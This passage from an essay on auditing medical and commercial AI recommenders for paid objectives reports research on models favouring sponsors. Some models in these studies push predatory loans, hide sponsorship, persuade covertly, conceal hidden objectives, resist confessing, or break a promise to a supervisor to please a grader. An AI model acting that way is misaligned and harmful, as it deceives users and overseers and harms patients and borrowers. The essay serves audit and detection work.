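Whether anyone intended the bias affects how to fix it, though it makes no difference to a patient who pays more for the same ingredient. A company can end a deliberate bias by cancelling the deal and removing whatever it added, whereas an accidental one may require different data or more training. The distinction also becomes less clear over time. If staff discover that their chatbot favours an advertiser's drug and leave it that way because the advertiser is a good customer, they have arguably adopted the bias as an objective.

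When the sponsor changes, a paid preference should move to the new one, while an accidental preference for famous brands should stay much the same. Several recent experiments chose sponsors at random to distinguish the two.

### Drug advertisements and medical advice

The experiment most relevant to medicine tested whether drug advertisements change which drugs models choose. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the ad and 47.6 percent with it. The increase equals about a fifth of the responses that would otherwise have chosen a different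 drug.

The ad contained no instruction to recommend anything, and nobody told the model that a payment depended on its answer. The blog post *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models, but no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. So showing a language model an ad does not always bias it, though the experiment does not explain why the models differed.

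The extra recommendations mostly came from near-ties. The models often moved from one appropriate drug to another, and the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. In four combinations of model and case, however, the advertised drug went from 0 to 100 percent of answers. A small effect could produce this jump. A model that gives the same answer every time will choose one drug in every trial even if it only slightly prefers that drug, so a slight push toward another can reverse all its answers, as in the ranking example.

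The answers gave readers little warning. In a subset where the models explained their choices freely, only 29.9 percent of responses mentioned the ad, ranging from 5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7 percent of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4 percent for other responses. The models expressed the same confidence with or without the ad.

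The study did not test whether doctors or patients would have acted on the advice. It also put the ad directly into the model's input text, which a chatbot's owner can avoid doing.

### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a more direct conflict of interest. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines. The user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so the airlines' fame cannot explain the result.

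In a second test, the user asked to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative, often without telling the user it was sponsored.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship of an alternative it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
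| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of these four models, Claude 4.5 Opus gave way to the sponsor least often but also disclosed the sponsorship least often, so neither measure can be used to infer the other. Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, whereas Grok did so about 95 percent of the time. The missing disclosure probably harms users less when the sponsored flight is described neutrally. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights from any model, and the pain alert's screens contained none either.

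Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula much like the ranking model to the models' choices. They told the models how wealthy the user was and what commission the company would earn, and then estimated how much each consideration counted:

```
utility to the model = β × (utility to user) + γ × (utility to company)
```

Dividing by β turns this into the earlier formula, with w equal to γ/β. Most models responded to the user's interests, but less consistently to the size of the commission. Many strongly tended to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the amounts, which the formula captured with a separate constant. So sponsorship itself often affected recommendations more than the amount paid. If commercial systems behave the same way, a small payment might buy nearly as much influence as a large one.

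Models recommended the expensive flight to well-off users 64 percent of the time and to poorer users 49 percent of the time. The gap fits the idea of near-ties, since the extra cost matters less to a rich person, but that hardly excuses the 49 percent rate for the people who can least afford the difference.

When instructed to put the customer first, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. This is puzzling, and it suggests that an operator should test such an instruction before relying on it.

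### When the sponsored product is harmful

When Wu and colleagues gave models predatory lenders as sponsors, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71 percent of the time. A single recommendation can therefore harm users more than it would if sponsorship only decided between nearly equal options.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. When a user described being in financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any reply containing certain keywords, so one warning against a lender would also have counted. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that this inflated the rate by less than 2 percent.

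The drug experiment found no comparable rise in bad advice, perhaps partly because its ads came with no instruction to promote anything and the models had suitable drugs to choose from. In the loan experiment, the system prompt included an instruction to promote the sponsors, all of which were payday lenders. An instruction from the operator may therefore be more dangerous than an ad the model happens to read. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

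Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence for ordinary purchases, which is to ask first for a neutral table comparing the options. When the user did this, recommendations of the expensive sponsored flight fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent for the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero for the two OpenAI models. A table probably works well for flights because it puts the prices side by side. A patient comparing painkillers would need a column for overdose risk, and a patient who does not know about the risk will not think to ask for one.

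The exact percentages in this research may be inaccurate because other language models scored many of the replies. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, a limit on the length of the scoring model's output made the rate of sponsored flight recommendations appear to be 4.7 percent. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones in these experiments, but the problem has not necessarily shrunk. In Wu and colleagues' tests, larger models treated users better in some model families and worse in others.

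### Whether people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

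| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

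The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the group where the chatbot openly tried to persuade, only 22.3 percent of people noticed any bias.

Moving sponsored books to the top had little effect, but persuasive wording from a chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. The ranking model does not account for this because it covers only which option the user sees, while a chatbot can also change how good that option seems. Asking the chatbot to hide the persuasion weakened the effect but did not remove it, so a company that wanted to avoid detection would have to give up some sales.

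The labels made surprisingly little difference. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant, even though participants had also been warned beforehand. This gives little reason to expect a label to cancel the influence of a persuasive chatbot. Labels may still work in some cases, since the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit and people may be less careful with a free book than with a drug.

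Participants also did not seem to feel worse off. Those who used a chatbot reported more satisfaction than those who used the search engine. People who had faced persuasion kept their book about as often as the others when offered a dollar in its place. A company that rewarded its model for satisfied users would therefore have had little reason to train the persuasion out of it. The share of people keeping their book dropped only after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

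### Advertising in general chatbots

Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. Google put ads in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025. OpenAI added ads to ChatGPT in early 2026. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only those on the free and low-cost plans see ads.

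When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence the answers and would appear separately, with labels. OpenAI has since said that a language model works out what the user wants from the conversation, and an auction decides which ads fill the available space (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). This system runs apart from the one that writes the replies, so a delay in choosing an ad does not hold up the answer (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*).

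If the answering model never reads the ads, the effect that the Mount Sinai researchers measured should not occur in ChatGPT. This safeguard also keeps the advertiser's identity out of the operator's instructions. But it only separates the two systems while they run, so ad results could still influence how OpenAI trains or evaluates the answering model. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's expanded tools for measuring how well ads work. If managers preferred versions of the model that led to more ad revenue, its answers could shift towards topics and phrasings that sell, even though the model never saw an ad. There is no sign that OpenAI does this, but the separation it has described would not prevent it.

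Outside researchers have begun to study the live products. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees the ads. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews to see how much the recommendations varied and which sources the systems cited. It used the consumer websites as well as the APIs because most shoppers use the websites. Neither study was designed to test whether an advertiser's payment changes the answers, and there appears to be no published independent test of OpenAI's promise.

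In November 2026, WebMD Ignite began offering ChatGPT advertising to eligible US health systems in collaboration with OpenAI, according to *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026). A hospital that advertises its own services has a different interest from a drug maker, but if it earns money from surgery, it benefits when people with knee pain think of surgery first.

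### Clinical assistants and messages inside health records

OpenEvidence, the best-known chatbot for doctors, answers clinical questions by searching medical journals and guidelines. Two-thirds of US doctors use it, and investors recently valued the company at $15 billion, according to Stenlund (2026, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*). Doctors get the service for free, and as of 2025 the company made its money from advertising, including ads from drug companies.

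On December 4, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that OpenEvidence was offering hospitals free use of its assistant inside their health-record software. This resembles Practice Fusion's business in that doctors receive decision support that somebody else may be paying for, but the resemblance is not evidence of wrongdoing. A visible ad beside an answer is very different from a sponsor editing the answer, and it is unclear whether the hospital version will carry ads.

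Sponsorship is a greater risk when an assistant is built into the health record. A doctor who consults a separate website has to type in a question, whereas an assistant inside the record may be able to read the patient's diagnoses and medications. It could then give better advice, but the same information would let a sponsor's system identify patients whose treatment options are nearly tied, which Practice Fusion's fixed rules could not do.

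Drug companies also still buy messages to doctors inside ordinary health records. Firms such as OptimizeRx make a business of placing these messages, which may, for example, promote savings cards that lower a patient's costs. Like a banner, a savings-card message is recognisable as marketing, but it appears while the doctor is choosing a drug, so it too could determine the choice when two drugs seem about equally good.

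## How to audit a recommender for a paid objective

An auditor can look for a paid objective in what a recommender does, in its builders' records, and, if it learned from data, in the model and its training. The pain alert is a good practice case because we know that Purdue wanted more prescriptions for extended-release opioids (EROs), which is what an auditor should have found. Some tests that would have caught the alert work poorly on a language model, and the alert would have passed one of the most natural language-model tests.

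### Comparing the advice with a guideline

The simplest test is to invent patients, write down what an independent guideline advises for each, and see what the software does. The auditor has to choose the guideline. Practice Fusion and Purdue had attached a federal quality measure to their contract, and an auditor who accepted it as the standard would mostly have checked whether doctors assessed pain. Testing three invented patients against the obvious alternative, the CDC's opioid guideline, would have been enough.

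| Invented patient | What the guideline advised | What the alert did |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate minor injuries within ten weeks, no previous opioids | No ERO | Offered a menu that included EROs |
| Chronic pain, no previous opioids | Other treatments first, and a short-acting drug if an opioid is needed | Offered short-acting and long-acting opioids on the same line |
| High opioid dose, pain score of 2, no chronic pain diagnosis | Review the dose | Offered no plan |

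An auditor with a working copy of the software could have run this test on July 6, 2016, the day the alert went live, and the alert would have failed all three cases.

The result would have shown that the advice was bad, but not that anyone had paid for it, because careless designers also depart from guidelines. The direction of the errors is one clue. Careless errors should help and hurt a given company about equally often, but most of the alert's departures made an ERO prescription more likely. That would have been a good reason to ask who funded the alert.

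Many medical questions have no agreed answer to check a recommendation against. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited treatment advice without one. They wrote 19 descriptions of people who might seek mental health advice and collected 35,055 free-text answers from 41 language models. They also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments, including 139 medications, scoring each from −3 to +3 as a first choice. An auditor can compare the two sets of results to look for treatments that a model recommends often but rates poorly.

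Between 3 and 14 percent of each model's recommendations were for treatments it had rated below zero. Such a gap does not necessarily indicate bias. When a clinician asked about obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models recommended two antipsychotic drugs in more than 80 percent of answers, yet rated both slightly below zero. But 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned these drugs presented them as additions for patients who had only partly responded to another treatment. That is a sensible second step, but the models had rated the drugs as first treatments. Comparing recommendations with ratings also misses any bias that affects both equally.

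### Swapping the sponsor

If an auditor runs the same case twice and changes only the sponsoring company, any consistent change in the recommendation must come from the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues relied on this principle when they picked the sponsoring airlines at random.

The pain alert would have passed the test because it named no brand and its rules did not refer to a sponsor. This was part of the plan. According to the Department of Justice, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts described the proposal in August 2015 as including "unbranded clinical messaging" about EROs. An auditor of a language model can partly avoid this problem by counting recommendations for the sponsor's product, for its class of drugs, and for any drug.

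An auditor of a live product usually cannot choose the sponsor. The next best option is to compare the product's answers to the same questions before and after a sponsor's contract begins, and to do the same with a rival product that doesn't have that sponsor. If both products' answers change in the same way, the likely cause is something other than the contract, such as new medical evidence.

The wording of an auditor's questions can also affect the result. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated the preference for sponsored flights. Asking for a table can therefore help shoppers, but an auditor who always did so could miss the bias in a product. Auditors should word their questions as ordinary users would. They should also publish their code and raw answers so that others can find mistakes. Maier and colleagues found three errors in their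 own replication that had produced no warning and that the original paper's description had not ruled out.

### Missing options, warnings and questions

An auditor can check a fixed menu by listing every action the guideline recommends and seeing which ones are missing. The pain alert would have failed this test too, because it had no option to lower or stop an opioid and no warning about overdose.

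A language model has no fixed menu, so the auditor has to collect many answers and count how often each option or warning appears. Flathers and colleagues found that 539 of 541 answers mentioning a benzodiazepine for anxiety warned about dependence, set a time limit or noted that the drug was not a first choice. With that as a baseline, an auditor would quickly notice if a sponsored assistant did this only 80 percent of the time.

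Flathers and colleagues also put "no medication" and similar choices on their lists. The models ranked doing nothing first, or tied for first, in 93 percent of ratings for a person under ordinary stress. Drug companies rarely gain from that advice, so an auditor should check whether an assistant gives it less often after gaining a sponsor.

Omissions can depend on who is asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about treatment, the models recommended it in 92 percent of answers to clinicians but only 18 percent of answers to patients. The comparison is imperfect because the clinicians' version always named the diagnosis, while most of the patients' versions only described symptoms. Still, an auditor who poses only as a doctor could miss what an assistant leaves out for patients.

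An audit should check separately whether the recommender conceals prices. Wu and colleagues found that one model, Qwen 3 Next, did so roughly a quarter of the time when the comparison would have been unfavourable to the sponsor.

A system can also influence people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility with simulated shopping assistants. An auditor who recorded the pain alert's questions would have noticed that they covered only pain, not past overdoses or addiction.

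### Concentrating on near-ties

A small payment changes the recommendation only when the options' scores are nearly tied, so an auditor who tests random cases will waste most of them. In the ranking model, adding 0.05 to the sponsored option's score raised the share of users who saw it from 50 to 55 percent. An auditor needs about 1,560 cases with the sponsorship and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. Among users for whom the options' scores are within 0.05 of each other, the share rises from 50 to 100 percent, and 20 cases in each group would be more than enough.

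In practice, nobody can measure the difference between two drugs so precisely. The auditor could instead ask physicians with no ties to either company to choose between the drugs for a range of patients, and keep the cases where the physicians split about evenly.

This test would not have worked on the pain alert, because the software showed the same menu to everyone who triggered it. The near-ties arose in the doctors' judgments, so the auditor would have had to test doctors with different versions of the menu. The test can also miss the worst recommendations. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 often recommended a predatory loan that was not nearly tied with the alternative, so an auditor should add cases in which the sponsored option is clearly wrong.

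### Payments, edits and success measures

Auditing the records would have been the best way to discover why the pain alert existed. The auditor would have needed to find out who paid, who asked for each change, and what the sponsor would count as success.

The contract only named Purdue as the funder, but the budgets would have shown that the money came from marketing. An auditor who compared the drafts from early 2016 would also have noticed that extended-release opioids had appeared as a treatment option, and could have traced the change to a request from Purdue's director of eMarketing.

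The success measure would have confirmed that the alert had a paid objective. In July 2015, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts had told Purdue's marketers that the programme could help meet "the strategic commercial needs of the pain franchise". The notes from the kickoff call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs. All this evidence existed before the launch, when the sales forecast was already more than a year old, so an auditor with full access could have stopped the alert before any doctor saw it.

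Full access is hard to get. Even the materials submitted for Purdue's own legal review left out the commercial purpose. An auditor should ask the sponsor as well as the vendor, ask several people for the same document, and assume that the contract will reveal less than any other document.

For a language model, the important records show who changed what, and they should include the author and date of every system prompt version, the reason for adding each data source, and the metric staff used to choose between versions.

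### Inspecting the reward, the data and the model

The pain alert had no training to inspect, and reading its rules would only have helped an auditor to repeat the guideline test.

With a learned system, the auditor can start by checking whether the reward counts purchases or clicks on sponsored products. If a separate program scores the answers, the auditor can give it pairs of answers that differ only in the name of the drug. A program that consistently scores the sponsor's drug higher will train the system to favor that drug. The auditor can also search the training data for articles that sponsors paid for. The auditor will find it much harder to establish what the model has learned from the reward, the scores and the data.

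In the best-known experiment on this problem, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret objective and then challenged other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

1. They trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that these programs liked recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate did not belong.
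2. They trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It then began to exploit others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.
3. They trained it not to reveal this objective when people asked about it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams provoked odd behaviour through conversation and searched the training data, which still contained the documents about the supposed flaws. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

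This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the experiment was small, and one team's failure doesn't show that conversation alone is never enough. Marks and colleagues themselves found a technique that needs no access to the training data. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned not to reveal its objective as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

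Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and used another language model as the investigator. None of the behaviours was a commercial sponsorship, but some were similar, such as subtle self-promotion and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and succeeded if any was right.

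The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many plain-text openings for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Having the suspect model write users' messages, again with help from a second model, worked 53.2 percent of the time. This method was especially good at exposing models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. On its own, the suspect model kept inventing users who worked there.

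Tools that examined the models' internal activity were less useful overall. One of them, which pushed the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3 percent. It often produced false confessions, and the investigator wasted time following them up.

Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to expose than models that had learned it from example conversations. The hardest models to expose had learned from conversations and received stronger training against confessing. For these, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. So if a vendor trained its assistant on thousands of conversations that subtly favoured a sponsor, an auditor might find nothing by questioning it.

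Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often had good evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. An auditor with a list of sponsors already knows which explanations to test, which is a strong reason to audit the records first.

### Whether a model serves its grader or its users

A model may also learn to pursue whatever it thinks earns a high score, even when this conflicts with what its users or developers want. Such a model might promote a sponsor's drug simply because it believed that sales counted towards its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this behaviour.

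A model whose goal is to help users and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as helping users earns a high score. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. They taught one copy that the grader, the program that scores its answers, favors one style of code and that users prefer another. They taught the other copy the reverse. If both copies write in the style they were taught the grader favors, the model is following the grader.

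They could have just described the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer.

They measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds, which can register changes even when a behaviour is already very common or very rare:

```
gap = ln(p1 / (1 − p1)) − ln(p2 / (1 − p2))

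p1   how often the model does X if it believes the grader wants X
     and the other party does not
p2   how often it does X if it believes the reverse
```

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the favoured party in nearly every test of the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. It did worse on the model trained to please users, which often still seemed to favour the grader, perhaps because that training had not worked very well.

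They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 during training. The model also increasingly followed the grader on tests of coding style, though the trend was weaker on some tasks.

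An auditor could adapt this method to sponsorship. The auditor would teach one copy of a clinical assistant that its grader rewards sales of drug A and that patients do better on drug B, and teach a second copy the reverse. If each copy recommended the drug it had been taught was rewarded, the assistant would be unsafe to train on any measure connected with sales. The auditor would need thousands of documents to teach each belief and the vendor's permission to retrain copies of its model. Højmark and colleagues tested the method mostly on coding, so it might work less well on medical advice.

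### Which tests would have caught the pain alert

| Test | Access the auditor needs | Would it have caught the pain alert? | Weakness with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare advice with a guideline | A working copy | Yes, on the first day, but only as bad advice | Experts may disagree, and answers vary with the wording |
| Swap the sponsor | Control over the prompt or sponsor list | No, because it named no brand | Misses a bias that training has already built in |
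| Look for missing options and warnings | A working copy and a full list | Yes | Takes many answers and careful scoring |
| Concentrate on near-ties | A working copy and independent physicians | No, because everyone saw the same menu | Misses clearly harmful recommendations |
| Trace payments | Contracts and budgets | Partly, because the money came from marketing | Sellers may pay for web pages instead of paying the vendor |
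| Trace edits | Drafts, emails and version history | Yes | A bias can come from data that nobody chose for that reason |
| Find the success measure | Plans, staff bonuses and reports to sponsors | Yes | An innocent measure, such as user satisfaction, can reward persuasion |
| Inspect rules, reward and data | Code and training records | Partly, because the code contained no sales goal | There may be too much data to read |
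| Search for a hidden objective | The model, and ideally its parameters and training data | Not applicable | Often fails on models with training against confessing |
| Change the model's beliefs | Permission to retrain copies | Not applicable | Expensive, and mostly tested on coding |

Anyone with an ordinary account could probably have run the guideline test and noticed the missing warnings, but they would have needed the records to show that the purpose was to sell opioids.

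### "Where would you find the fingerprints?"

The main objection to relying on records is that a learned system may not leave any. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Nathaniel Mendell, the former acting U.S. attorney who asked where investigators would find the fingerprints, added that "AI makes it more difficult to trace those breadcrumbs" than even a sophisticated algorithm does. In the pain alert, a marketer's request led to a particular line in a menu, but in a language model the same preference might be spread across billions of numbers, none of which means "recommend this drug".

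This is a serious problem for anyone who has only the model. But people have to arrange a sponsorship. Somebody has to persuade the sponsor to pay, the money has to come out of a budget, and the sponsor will want evidence that it worked. Before the meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion had instructions to report whether the alerts "change prescribing behavior". A company that sponsored a chatbot would presumably want a similar report, and its writers would have to decide what to count. Most of the evidence against Practice Fusion concerned dealings of this kind, and very little depended on how the software worked.

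*DeepSeek for healthcare*, a paper about models that serve a state's interests, makes a stronger form of the objection, arguing that deliberate manipulation of a medical model may be harder to identify and fix than unintentional bias. This is plausible when the auditor can only test behaviour, since someone hiding a bias can learn which tests to avoid. It is less convincing when the auditor can read the company's files, because deliberate manipulation takes planning and people usually write plans down. The auditor would not have access to a foreign government's files, however.

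Bias that nobody intended may leave no email or payment to the vendor for an audit to find. Flathers and colleagues found that models asked about apps recommended the meditation apps Headspace and Calm in all 19 of their cases. The models were also about twice as likely to use the brand name Zoloft, with or without the generic name, when answering patients as when answering clinicians. Flathers and colleagues could not tell whether the models used brand names because of marketing or in an attempt to use familiar words.

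An auditor can still measure the bias and report it, and the vendor can then no longer truthfully say that it did not know. If the vendor's managers decide to keep the bias because a sponsor likes it, their discussion of the report is the kind of evidence that Mendell worried about losing. But if they try to fix the bias and fail, patients still get biased advice even though nobody has done anything wrong. Rules requiring vendors to correct a measured bias, whatever its cause, would cover this case better than a law about kickbacks.

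### An audit plan for an invented clinical assistant

Suppose a company gives hospitals a free assistant that answers doctors' questions inside the health record. Four drug companies fund the assistant, and one of them makes drug A, which independent physicians consider about as good as drug B for many patients.

The auditor starts with the documents, because they show which drugs and patients to test.

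| Documents to demand | What would cause concern |
|---|---|
| Contracts, invoices and the sponsors' internal approval forms | Marketing money, or a price that somebody justified by expected sales |
| Every version of the system prompt, with its author and date | A change that a sponsor requested |
| Definitions of rewards and labels, and lists of data sources | Credit for prescriptions or clicks, or articles that sponsors paid for |
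| Results of tests between versions | Staff chose a version because it raised sponsors' revenue |
| Reports to sponsors and staff bonus plans | Success means higher sales of a drug or its class |

A private auditor cannot subpoena sponsors, so hospitals should insist that every sponsorship contract give the auditor access to the sponsor's files on the deal. The auditor should also interview engineers and sales staff separately.

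The next step is to prepare 600 test cases. Drugs A and B are nearly tied in 400 of them, drug A would be a clear mistake in 100, and the patient needs no drug in the other 100. Physicians with no ties to the sponsors write down acceptable answers before anyone runs the tests.

The vendor supplies two versions of the assistant, one with all the sponsors' instructions, advertisements and documents, and one without them. The auditor gives each case to both versions, in the words a busy doctor would use, then counts recommendations for drug A, for its class and for any drug, and records missing warnings and the questions the assistant asks. A language model can do most of the scoring if people check a sample. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, the scoring model agreed with human coders on whether an answer advised against a treatment about as well as the coders agreed with each other. But it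 was also one of the models being audited, and an auditor should avoid using an audited model as the scorer.

The model keeps whatever it learned from the sponsors' material even after that material is removed. The auditor should also run the cases on an unrelated assistant and, if possible, on a version of the model from before the sponsorship.

For the near-ties, the auditor compares how many answers move towards drug A when the sponsors' material is present with how many move away from it:

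```
net shift      = (toward − away) / n
standard error = √(toward + away − (toward − away)² / n) / n
```

If 60 of the 400 answers move towards drug A and 20 move away, the net shift is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.7 to 14.3. A reasonable rule would be to suspend the sponsorship if the whole interval is above 3 points, pass the assistant on this test if it is entirely below 3, and add cases otherwise. With 12 answers moving towards the drug and 10 away, the interval would run from −1.8 to 2.8, and the assistant would pass. Repeating the same case many times does not count as adding cases, because the answers will tend to agree.

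The 3-point threshold is a compromise, since a lower one would require many more cases. If near-ties make up 5 percent of a million prescribing decisions a month, a 3-point shift still changes 1,500 of them. Purdue's deal could have paid for itself with far fewer changed decisions. The auditor should therefore treat a sales target in the records as a failure even if the assistant passes every test. One confirmed case where the sponsors' material led the assistant to recommend drug A when it was clearly wrong should also be enough to suspend the sponsorship.

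The auditor needs to repeat the tests whenever the assistant changes, and someone other than the vendor may change it. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested offered a fixed, dated version. Flathers and colleagues also cite work by Roy Perlis (2026) showing that a model's advice on depression can shift without any change to its parameters or prompt. The vendor should keep an unaltered copy of each version, including the documents the assistant could search.

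The last decision is who pays the auditor. Practice Fusion had to pay its outside reviewer's usual hourly rates, but prosecutors supervised the work, and the reviewer had to report any suspected crime to them immediately. The Justice Department said the company could still try to withhold documents by claiming legal privilege. Our invented vendor has no prosecutor watching it, so if it chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor's desire to be hired again would create a conflict of interest much like the one under investigation.

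It would be better for the vendor to pay a fixed fee in advance into an account that the hospitals control, and for the hospitals to choose the auditor for a limited term. Hospitals that receive free software may still not want to learn that they should stop using it, so the auditor should have the right to publish the results without anyone's permission. But it should keep some test cases secret so that the vendor cannot train the assistant to pass them.
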